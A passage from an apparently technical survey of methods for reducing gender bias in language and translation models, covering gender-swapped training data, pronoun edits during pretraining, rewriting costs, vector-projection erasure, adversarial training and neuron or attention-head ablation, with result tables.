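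| Model and training | Stereotype score (50 is ideal) | Language score (higher is better) | CrowS-Pairs (50 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unchanged | 59.95 | 79.87 | 58.01 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.55 | 68.41 | 54.96 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 63.17 | 77.46 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.34 | 69.61 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 50.76 |

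The language score is the percentage of cases in which a model assigns a higher probability to a meaningful continuation than to a meaningless one. Plain swaps lowered it by 11.5 points for BERT and 7.9 for GPT-2, and Context-CDA recovered most of the loss. Context-CDA's advantage over plain swaps in reducing bias was much smaller, about one point on the stereotype score, and plain swaps did slightly better for GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs.

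Parihar and colleagues corrected five small models, the largest of which, Llama-3.2-1B, has about one billion parameters. The model that rewrote the sentences was eight times that size. By the same rule of thumb, rewriting the text takes more compute than one round of training on it. A developer of a leading model doesn't have a much larger model to do the rewriting, and the rewriting model may add gender associations of its own. Parihar and colleagues also warn that the filter may discard useful sentences because they are complex.

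Plain swaps can still greatly reduce measured bias in small models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) trained BERT further on fewer than 7,000 sentences, half of them swapped copies. In test sentences about 60 occupations, the pronoun BERT preferred, "he" or "she", was on average about 2.4 times as likely as the other before this further training and 1.06 times as likely afterwards. But they had chosen training sentences that mentioned the same 60 occupations, so the test doesn't show whether the improvement extends to others.

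### Errors that grow with the corpus

A gender-swapping program repeats a mistake in its word list wherever the affected word occurs. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs the singular "baron" with the plural "baronesses". It also pairs "masters" with "mistresses", which would turn "masters the violin" into "mistresses the violin". Mistakes like these are easy to correct in a small dataset, but in a large corpus one bad entry can produce thousands of faulty sentences before anyone notices.

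Names are harder to swap because they indicate gender but have no obvious counterparts. Changing only the pronoun in "Mark said he was tired" produces "Mark said she was tired". Zhao and colleagues avoided this by replacing names with codes, but *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) argues that real text contains names, so the associations between names and gender remain when people use the system. Naik and colleagues left out sentences with names, which would exclude much of a news corpus.

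A third option is to swap the names too. *It's All in the Name* (2019) paired the 2,500 most frequent male names in US records with the 2,500 most frequent female ones, matching them by frequency and by how strongly they indicate gender. Frequency matters because a rare female name that replaced a common male one would appear mostly in contexts written about men and become a new marker of those contexts.

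Swapping the names of real people creates false statements about them. Queen Victoria became "King Victor" in PANDA. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, a program changed the US treasury secretary Timothy Geithner to "Cynthia Geithner" and, in the same sentence, "this guy" to "this feminine". People wrote the PANDA examples, but four experts who checked 300 of them found changed facts in 44.7% and incomplete or incorrect rewrites in 25.7%.

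Qian and colleagues accept such inventions for research but warn against using the method where facts matter, such as in detecting misinformation. The same concern applies to a language model that people consult for information. Qian and colleagues suggest recognising well-known people and leaving references to them unchanged. That would preserve the facts, but men would still be the large majority of well-known people in the data, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in web text.

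Other copies are implausible even when they mention nobody real. For example, "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March", which is rarely true. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens every association between gender and other words, whether or not it is a stereotype. Exempting some words would require a separate list for every language.

The easiest way to complete a swapped pair in a parallel corpus is to have an existing system translate the new English sentence, but a biased system can undo the swap. If it translates "The doctor" in "The doctor finished her work" as the masculine "Der Arzt", the new pair teaches the mistake that the copy was supposed to correct. This may be why the English–German system trained from scratch on such translations became no more accurate. Naik and colleagues also tried translating the swapped sentences, in both directions,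 and got worse results than when they edited each side separately. They suspect that the translation systems had the same bias that the swapping was meant to remove.

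## Changing gendered text during language-model pretraining

Researchers can test whether the words in a corpus cause a model's bias without training a new model from scratch. They alter the text that follows a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and retrain from that point. Everything else stays the same, so a consistent difference between the original and retrained models must come from the altered words.

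### Replacing "he" with "she" at the end of training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind on Pythia, a family of English language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens of public text, in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints of each.

The researchers repeated the last 7% of training, or 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens. Starting from a checkpoint saved computing time, since repeating 7% of the largest model's training takes about 2,300 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with 33,500 for the full run.

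The replacement was one-way, so nearly all the gendered pronouns in the altered text were feminine. The experiment could therefore test whether pronouns matter, but not what a balanced corpus would do. Masculine pronouns may still have been the majority over the whole of training. If they made up 70% of the gendered pronouns in the original text, changing the last 7% of training would lower their share only to about 65% (0.93 × 70%).

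The researchers measured stereotyping with an adapted version of WinoBias. One item reads "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were", and the model must choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". Nothing in the sentence indicates the librarian's gender, so the choice depends on which gender the model associates with the job. A score of 1 means the model always picks the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 is chance.

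The score fell at every size. In the 6.9-billion model it dropped below 0.5, so the model ended up leaning against the stereotypes.

A fall towards 0.5 is hard to interpret, however. If half the jobs in the test are stereotypically female, a model that always answers "her" scores 0.5, because it matches the stereotype for every librarian and for none of the movers. Training on text with almost no masculine pronouns could easily produce such a model, and it would appear unbiased on this test. A score clearly below 0.5 needs a different explanation, since the model must answer "her" more often for movers than for librarians. Perhaps the original text used "he" most often near male-dominated jobs, so most of the new feminine pronouns ended up there.

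Bias also fell at every model size on CrowS-Pairs, which compares a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, and the drop was clearest in the larger models. Among the unaltered models, larger ones looked more biased than smaller ones on CrowS-Pairs but less biased on WinoBias. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues could not tell whether the instability came from the models or the test. The altered models did nearly as well as the originals on LAMBADA, a test of general ability in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.

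### Editing only the documents that mention certain jobs

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, turned the approach into a general procedure with three stages:

1. Select test items on which the model shows the behaviour in question at some checkpoint.
2. Search the text that the model processed just before that checkpoint for documents related to those items.
3. Edit these documents, return to the previous checkpoint and retrain.

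The researchers applied it to two OLMo 2 models. For gender, they used 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model had to identify which of the two people the pronoun referred to. The researchers kept the pairs where the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't.

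They then found every document that mentioned one of the jobs and changed all the stereotyped pronouns in it to the other gender. For a mostly male job, every "he" became "she", whether or not it referred to the person with that job. In an article about a developer and a mayor, the mayor's pronouns would change too.

| Model | Change in the documents | Sentence pairs tested | Documents changed (%) | Tokens changed (%) |
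|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | "he" to "she", mostly male jobs | 82 | 12.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 billion parameters | "she" to "he", mostly female jobs | 91 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters | "he" to "she", mostly male jobs | 29 | 7.7 | 0.4 |
| 7 billion parameters | "she" to "he", mostly female jobs | 18 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

Nadkarni and colleagues defined bias as accuracy on the stereotyped sentences minus accuracy on the others. Bias fell in all four experiments but did not disappear. The smaller model started with more bias and had a larger reduction. The paper plots these changes without listing exact values. Exact values would seem more precise than the experiment was, because one changed answer in a group of 18 pairs moves accuracy by 5.6 percentage points.

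Selecting pairs that a model has already got wrong creates another problem, because some of those errors happened by chance and would disappear if the training were repeated. The researchers saw such variation even when they retrained on identical text, and they attribute it to the way training is spread over many processors. To account for it, they trained each version three times and compared the runs on edited text with repeat runs on the original text.

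In Pythia, the effect grew with model size, whereas in OLMo 2 the smaller model changed more. The OLMo 2 result may have nothing to do with size. The smaller model trained on altered text for 500 steps and the larger one for 150, at different points in training, and a larger share of the smaller model's documents were altered.

The remaining bias could come from text the models had already processed, or from words the edit didn't change, such as names and "businessman". A parallel experiment on facts suggests how incomplete such edits can be. When the researchers replaced every document in which two related terms such as "Paris" and "France" appeared together, the models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than that of always giving the most common answer.

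### What retraining has not settled

Both experiments support the claim that pronouns in pretraining text cause some of the bias. They measured bias mainly through pronouns and jobs, so the results reveal little about how a model describes women or which characters it invents. Both also used English, where changing a pronoun rarely affects other words. In Spanish or German, the same edit would require the grammatical repairs that gender-swapping programs often get wrong.

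A model's choice of pronouns depends on more than its training text. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models of the same size on the same data, up to two trillion tokens. One model in each pair learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, as BERT does, and the other learned to predict the next word. Both kinds favoured masculine pronouns in sentences about people at work, but the fill-in models chose neutral pronouns much more often. The researchers had to use different methods to get answers from the two kinds of model, which may account for part of the gap.

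Neither the Pythia nor the OLMo 2 experiment tested whether the effect persists after post-training. FairBERTa, the 2022 model trained on rewritten text, provides some indirect evidence. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned it and ordinary RoBERTa on five language tasks, then changed the gender, race or age of people in the test questions and counted how many answers changed.

| Answers that changed (%; lower is better) | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
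|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on ordinary task data | 4.66 | 3.57 |
| After fine-tuning on rewritten task data | 3.23 | 3.19 |

The advantage from pretraining survived ordinary fine-tuning, but it nearly disappeared when the researchers also rewrote the fine-tuning data, which is tiny compared with the 160 gigabytes of pretraining data. A developer who can rewrite only one dataset might therefore benefit more from rewriting the fine-tuning data. The evidence is limited because these are classification models and the same rewriter altered both the training data and the test questions. Post-training can have much larger effects on chat models. In OLMo 3, for example, instruction data more than doubled the odds of a female character.

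### Finding the documents

Nadkarni and colleagues warn that their procedure becomes much harder on a complete pretraining corpus, which contains billions of documents. The text between two checkpoints may contain several million. They write that only the simplest matching methods, such as searching for terms, are computationally feasible on a complete corpus. One of their alternatives to term searching uses a neural network to convert every document into numbers and compare it with every test item. They also rule out having GPT-5 judge the relevance of every document, even when there are only a few million.

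Text about people in gendered roles is easier to find than text on most subjects, because a program can search for job titles and pronouns. The search will pick up false matches, such as "nurse" used as a verb or "Baker" as a surname, but the rewriting model can leave those documents unchanged. It will also miss people whose gender is indicated only by a name.

### What a rewrite would cost

The English–German corpus is too large to edit by hand, since reading and rewriting its 34.5 million sentences would take one editor more than five years. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives the price of GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 27 tokens per sentence, the model could read and rewrite the whole corpus for about $11,000.

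For a pretraining corpus, the estimate needs more assumptions:

1. The corpus has three trillion tokens, like Dolma.
2. A term search selects 20% of the documents. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo model, the two edits affected 12.1% and 7.1% of the documents, or at most 19.2% together.
3. The selected documents contain a third of all tokens, because documents that match a search tend to be long. In the experiments on facts, one set with 24.0% of the documents had 37.3% of the tokens.
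4. The rewritten documents are as long as the originals.

The model then has to read one trillion tokens, which costs $2 million, and write one trillion, which costs $10 million. Writing costs less if the model only lists the changes and a simple program applies them. The two edits to the smaller OLMo model changed at most 1.3% of all tokens, which is 39 billion in a corpus of this size. If describing each change takes ten tokens, the output costs $3.9 million instead of $10 million.

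A developer could also run a smaller model on rented processors. An eight-billion-parameter model would need 3.2 × 10²² calculations to read and write these documents, by the rule of thumb of two calculations per parameter for each token. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) assumes that a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion calculations a second. Generating text is less efficient than training, so the table uses a tenth of that speed. The table's upper figure uses the $14.21 an hour that *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* reports for Nvidia's newer B200, without allowing for the B200's higher speed.

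| Method | Three trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens, as for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol writes out the selected documents | $12 million | $60 million |
| GPT-6-sol lists only the changes | $6 million | $30 million |
| Eight-billion-parameter model, 222,000 GPU-hours for the smaller corpus | $0.4–3.2 million | $2–16 million |

These figures leave out staff, failed attempts and any reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Failed attempts can use more compute than the final run. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus written entirely by language models. Producing the final version took 6,145 GPU-hours, but the whole project took 16,044. At the same ratio, the costs in the table would be 2.6 times as high.

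Rewriting adds proportionally less computation when the model being trained is larger. *It's All Training* cites 7.2 × 10²³ calculations for training the smallest Llama 3 model, which has eight billion parameters. Rewriting a third of its 15 trillion training tokens with a model of the same size would add about 22%. For a 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, the same rewriting would add about 0.4%. A developer can also use the rewritten corpus to train several models, which spreads the added computation across them.

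So editing a whole corpus by machine is possible, and developers already process pretraining text on this scale for other purposes. The machine translations in *MultiSynt/MT*, for example, total roughly 3.6 trillion tokens if they are as long as the originals, more than three times the output estimated for the smaller corpus. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a project closer to editing, which inserts short reflections into pretraining documents to influence a model's values. Its largest run trained a three-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Neither project aimed to change how the text portrays men and women.

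### What checking the edits would cost

Checking all the edits by hand would cost far more than making them. At five seconds for every 27 tokens, people would need about 51 million hours to read the one trillion rewritten tokens. At $20 an hour, that would cost about $1 billion, more than 80 times the cost of the most expensive rewrite of the same corpus.

A random sample is enough to estimate how often the edits go wrong. Reviewing 10,000 passages at one minute each takes 167 hours and costs about $3,300 at the same wage. If 5% of the edits are faulty, the standard error is 0.2 percentage points. But reviewing a sample does not find the errors outside it. If the documents averaged as many tokens as those in *MultiSynt/MT*, the rewrite would cover about 930 million documents, and a 1% error rate would leave more than nine million of them faulty.

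A second language model could check every rewrite. Reading each one alongside its original would take two trillion input tokens and cost $4 million with GPT-6-sol, plus a small amount for the verdicts. The check's reliability would depend on the model's judgment. When Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 decide whether documents were relevant to a question, its agreement with a human had a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A current model might do better, since that was a 2025 model set to minimal reasoning and doing a different task. The uncertainty filter that Parihar and colleagues used can't replace this check, because a fluent sentence can still change the gender of the wrong person.

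Even a rewrite without visible mistakes can do little to reduce bias. Trhlik and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to rewrite the toxic sentences in their small corpus while keeping the meaning. A small model trained on the result was only slightly less biased than one trained on the original text, and deleting the toxic sentences worked better. They suspect that the rewriting introduced Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. Llama was instructed to remove toxicity, not to change anyone's gender, so a rewrite aimed at gender might do better.

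A rewriter trained specifically to change gender and race did work in experiments by Trhlik and colleagues. On the same corpus, this method, developed by Qian and colleagues, reduced bias more than plain gender-swapped copies did and slightly improved general performance. Small trials like this could show whether a rewriter works before a developer pays to use it on trillions of tokens. Across a range of debiasing methods, the small model's changes in bias and performance closely tracked BERT's, with a correlation of 0.98. BERT is itself tiny by current standards, and Trhlik and colleagues advise developers to confirm promising results on larger models.

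## Removing gender from a model's internal representations

Rewriting a corpus only helps a developer who has the resources to train a model on it. A developer with a trained model can instead look for the numbers inside it that encode gender and remove or change them. This takes little computing power, however large the training corpus was. But finding all of those numbers is hard, and a translation system needs some of them to translate "she" correctly.

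### A gender direction among word vectors

Language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to …" by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied this arithmetic to a popular set of vectors trained on Google News articles and got "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …".

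Each vector in the set has 300 numbers, and the researchers scaled them all to a length of 1. Their correction has four steps:

1. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and subtract one vector from the other in each pair.
2. Find the direction that accounts for most of the variation in these differences. The vector of length 1 in that direction is g, the gender direction.
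3. Remove this direction from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescale the result to length 1.
4. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

The third step replaces a word's vector w with

w − (w·g)g

where w·g, the inner product, is the sum of the products of matching numbers. It measures how far the word leans towards one gender. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender.

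A two-dimensional example shows the calculation. Let g be (1, 0), so that the first number measures gender and the second measures everything else. Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6), "he" is (−0.8, 0.6) and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8). The inner product also measures similarity, so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.96 to "she" (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) and 0 to "he". The gender component of "nurse", w·g, is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. "Nurse" now has a similarity of 0.6 to both pronouns.

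The last of the four steps can remove useful distinctions. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a model with equalised vectors could lose that difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offered a softer version that corrects less but keeps the vectors closer to the originals.

### What one projection leaves behind

The corrected word vectors still reveal the words' old gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "she" and the 500 that had leaned most towards "he", excluding a list of inherently gendered terms. A program given no information about gender sorted the corrected vectors into two groups, which matched the words' old gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled words and tested it on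 4,000 others. It identified the old gender of 88.88% of them, compared with 98.25% before the correction.

The correction changes how close a neutral word is to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how close it is to other neutral words. Splitting the second number in the earlier example into two shows why. The first of the two new numbers might reflect whether a word tends to occur in text about care and offices or in text about ships and armies.

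| Word | Original vector | After removing g and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) |

The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. The similarity between "nurse" and "captain" rises from −0.18 to 0.28, so they are still far apart, and the sign of the middle number still indicates each word's old gender. Real vectors have 299 other directions, and many of them correlate with g because texts about women and men tend to cover different subjects.

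Some of the clustering has nothing to do with stereotypes, since the most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would be close together in any sensible set of vectors. But the pattern also held for job titles. The correlation between a job's original bias and the number of male-leaning words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. Gonen and Goldberg warn that software for screening job applications could still favour men by learning from such neighbouring words, even if it used no explicitly gendered words.

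### Removing direction after direction

If gender is spread over many directions, a program can keep removing them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called their version iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers, to predict gender.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until none does better than chance.

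After 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from a set of 150,000 word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, no better than guessing. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten that people had chosen, such as "she" minus "he", lowered it only to 80.7%.

However, a small neural network could still recover the gender of 85.0% of the words after all 35 rounds, because it can combine numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot. A language model's later layers can also combine numbers in these ways, so gender may still affect the output after being removed from one layer with this method.

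More rounds of INLP may not help much. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single well-chosen projection kept linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and disturbed other relations between words less. INLP did better on one test of word associations.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tried INLP on software that predicted people's professions from BERT's representations of their online biographies. The software recognised some professions more often in biographies of men and others more often in biographies of women. Removing gender roughly halved the typical gap, from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

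### Training a translator against a second network

Adversarial training builds the removal into the training process. A second network, the adversary, learns to guess gender from the model's internal representation, and the model's training penalises it whenever the guess succeeds. Fleisig and Fellbaum (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning*, applied this to T5, a Google language model, while fine-tuning it to translate English into French and German. At each step, the procedure moves the translator's weights in the direction opposite to

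∇L_P − (projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

L_P is the penalty for translation errors, and L_A is the adversary's penalty for wrong guesses. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which a penalty rises fastest. The first term reduces translation errors. The projection removes the part of that step that would affect the adversary's success. The last term makes the adversary's guesses worse, and α sets how strongly it does so.

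For each language, training used 100,000 sentence pairs containing gendered pronouns. The researchers tested two prediction targets for the adversary, which were how far the encoded sentence lay along a gender direction, calculated as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done, and which pronouns had appeared.

| Target language and method | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, baseline | 30.7 | 53.5 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
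| French, gender direction | 29.2 | 64.9 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| French, pronouns | 33.0 | 62.9 | 4.8 | 14.9 |
| German, baseline | 28.4 | 53.7 | 27.5 | 1.5 |
| German, gender direction | 31.5 | 72.7 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| German, pronouns | 29.9 | 78.9 | 10.0 | 0.8 |

With the gender direction, the gap between men and women shrank by 86% in French and 91% in German (the paper's abstract swaps the two languages).

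The system became better at translating gender even though it was trained to hide it. A likely reason is that the pronouns in the English training sentences were masked. The adversary had to guess gender from the remaining words, such as job titles, so training penalized the system mainly for encoding stereotypes. The WinoMT sentences still had their pronouns, which the system could use.

Some of the improvement may have come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the adversary, since BLEU rose in three of the four cases and hiding gender would not normally improve general translation quality. The method also needs a fair amount of data. Fleisig and Fellbaum had problems with translation quality in early English–Czech trials, which used about a tenth as many sentences.

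### Lower bias scores from worse models

A debiasing method can appear to work because it has damaged the model. StereoSet, a common test, gives a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated completion for each example. Its stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped completion than to the anti-stereotyped one. A model that chose at random would score 50, the ideal.

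Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, therefore measured both bias and language ability. They compared five methods:

- INLP.
- SentenceDebias, which extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to whole sentences.
- Further training on gender-swapped copies.
- Further training with more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.
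- Self-Debias, which changes nothing inside the model. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made likely.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The BERT and GPT-2 columns are not comparable because perplexity was computed differently for each model.

| Method | BERT, stereotype score | BERT, perplexity | GPT-2, stereotype score | GPT-2, perplexity |
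|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.28 | 4.5 | 62.65 | 30.2 |
| Gender-swapped copies | 59.61 | 4.1 | 64.02 | 35.3 |
| Dropout | 60.66 | 4.2 | 63.35 | 37.4 |
| INLP | 57.25 | 6.2 | 60.17 | 42.5 |
| SentenceDebias | 59.37 | 4.5 | 56.05 | 65.5 |
| Self-Debias | 59.34 | 5.5 | 60.84 | 31.9 |

SentenceDebias reduced bias the most, from 62.65 to 56.05, but more than doubled perplexity. INLP lowered the score for both models but raised perplexity by about 40%. Meade and colleagues considered Self-Debias the strongest method because it lowered bias consistently with little harm to GPT-2.

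The damage mostly disappeared once they fine-tuned the models on particular tasks. BERT's average score on language-understanding tasks was 77.74 without INLP and 76.76 with it. They suggest that fine-tuning restores essential information that debiasing had removed. If so, fine-tuning could also restore gender associations.

### Editing current language models

In BERT, GPT-2 and newer language models, each layer produces a new vector for each word, which depends on the surrounding text. The numbers in these vectors are called activations. Subtracting a gender direction from these activations while the model runs takes little computation. In a seven-billion-parameter model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, it takes about 16,000 calculations per layer for each token, compared with some 14 billion per token for the whole model.

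Removing gender from a model's internal representations also does little to reduce bias. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods on ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Each of their 160 experiments targeted one kind of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four.

| Method | Experiments in which the targeted stereotype score fell (%) |
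|---|---|
| Removing a direction in one layer | 35.0 |
| Removing it in the last five layers | 42.5 |
| Adding an instruction to the prompt | 45.0 |
| BiasEdit, which changes some of the weights | 72.5 |

A change with no real effect would lower the score about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. That result may be too favourable, because BiasEdit learned its changes from StereoSet examples. Its results also varied the most between models.

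Side effects were common. Chand and colleagues combined bias and language ability into one score:

language score × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where S is the stereotype score. It improved significantly for the targeted kind of bias in 20.6% of the experiments. In 31.5% of the measurements on untargeted kinds, it got significantly worse. A developer who corrects gender could therefore make a model more biased about religion or race, or less coherent when writing about them. These figures cover all four targets, and some of the tests were small. The one for religion had only 78 examples, so a single changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points. Smaller models generally lost more language ability, which is mildly encouraging for larger ones, but none of the ten was anywhere near the size of today's leading models.

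Editing weights more selectively has given better results. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, wanted a model to stop assuming that a salesperson is a man without forgetting that a king is one. They built on LEACE, an erasure method that finds the smallest change to a set of vectors X that removes their linear relation to gender, Z:

minimise the average of ‖PX − X‖² subject to Cov(PX, Z) = 0

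Here P is the matrix that edits the vectors, and Cov is the covariance. The researchers' own method, 2DAMA, also measures how strongly each direction relates to factual gender, as in "king" and "queen". It leaves a direction unchanged if that relation is sufficiently stronger than the direction's relation to the stereotype. The researchers merged the edit into the weights of about a third of the model's layers, in the upper-middle part, so the edited model takes no extra steps when it runs.

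To see how much each kind of gender affected the output, they fitted the equation

y = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b

to the model's answers. For a sentence such as "The salesperson laughed because …", y is the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she". The scores x_s and x_f state how male or female the word is by stereotype and by definition. An ideal edit would bring a_s to zero and leave a_f unchanged. The ΔS values in the table are for WinoBias.

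| Model | ΔS | Effect of stereotypes (a_s) | Effect of factual gender (a_f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 33.6 → 22.9 | 0.234 → 0.128 | 0.311 → 0.187 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 35.0 → 27.0 | 0.244 → 0.119 | 0.322 → 0.206 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36.8 → 18.7 | 0.262 → 0.140 | 0.333 → 0.209 |

The edit roughly halved the effect of stereotypes but also removed more than a third of the effect of factual gender. It slightly weakened other abilities too. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 63.5% on one set of reasoning questions and from 39.9% to 37.9% on a second.

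Researchers can also switch off individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), You, Nikeghbal and Diesner looked for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that respond mainly to feminine, masculine or gender-neutral English sentences. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms, with the neurons for the other two switched off. They report more precise control than two earlier methods gave, with fewer words of the wrong gender. But because the prompt already named the desired form, the experiment tested control over wording more than the removal of stereotypes.

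Most of these neurons were in the first three layers, whereas 2DAMA worked best in much later layers. Perhaps early layers recognise gendered words and later ones use that information to choose the next word. Either way, a developer can't assume that one part of the network holds all its information about gender.

### Why a translator cannot do without gender

To translate "The doctor finished her work" into German, a system has to link "her" to "doctor" and write "Ärztin". If an edit removes the gender information, the system falls back on its default, which is usually masculine.

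An experiment on three translation models shows how one-sided the damage can be. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) ranked the models' attention heads, the components that let a model draw on other words in the text, by how strongly each attended to "he" or "she" while the model produced a job title and its article. They then switched off the top few heads and counted how often the model's preferred article changed from the correct gender to the wrong one. The table gives the results for Italian.

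| Model | Heads switched off | Correct feminine forms that became masculine (%) | Correct masculine forms that became feminine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct, 7 billion parameters | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3 | 9.5 |
| GemmaX2, 9 billion | 12 of 672 | 49.6 | 8.2 |
| TowerPlus, 9 billion | 7 of 672 | 27.2 | 0.6 |

French and Spanish gave similar results, and switching off randomly chosen heads changed very little. Manna and colleagues conclude that the models produce masculine forms by default and need the pronoun to override that default.

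A model can default strongly to masculine forms and still use a pronoun that indicates gender. Manna and colleagues also measured minimal pair accuracy, the share of sentence pairs differing only in "he" or "she" for which both translations get the gender right. TowerPlus reached 87.0% in Spanish, the best result in the study, yet it chose masculine forms 92.8% of the time when nothing in the sentence indicated gender. Gemma 2, the general model it is based on, got only 20.4% of the pairs right. For sentences that state the gender, strengthening the link to the pronoun may therefore help more than erasing gender. The researchers suggest adjusting only the relevant attention heads, but they haven't tried it. They may also have missed other routes by which the pronoun affects the translation, because they looked only at heads that attend directly to it. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025)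 describes a 2018 attempt to control gender by switching off neurons in an older type of translation system, which was difficult because the information was spread widely through the network.

Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, to erase gender from its internal representations. When they tested it on WinoMT, the edit had the expected effect.

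| Edit | German ΔS | German ΔG | Czech ΔS | Czech ΔG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 3.7 | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| Plain erasure | 20.5 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| 2DAMA, keeping some factual gender | 22.6 | 3.3 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| 2DAMA, keeping more | 22.1 | −10.1 | 22.4 | 7.2 |

Plain erasure reduced stereotyping in both languages, but the gap between men and women nearly tripled in German and grew eightfold in Czech. Keeping some factual gender information solved the problem in German. In Czech, no setting brought the gap back to its original size, and the setting that came closest made the German system 10 points worse for men than for women. So a developer would have to tune the edit for each language.

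The edits also lowered translation quality. Scores for translations from English fell by about three points in German and between three and four in Czech on chrF, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one. Scores for translations into English barely changed.

### Whether an edit carries over to other languages

A developer who supports a hundred languages would want one edit that works in all of them. Limisiewicz and colleagues tested whether this is possible by using prompts in one language to find what to remove, then measuring bias in others. Each cell shows ΔS followed by ΔG.

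| Language of the prompts | German | Czech | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 / 11.1 | 21.2 / 7.9 | 7.0 / 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 / 3.3 | 15.1 / 21.6 | 4.0 / 31.3 |
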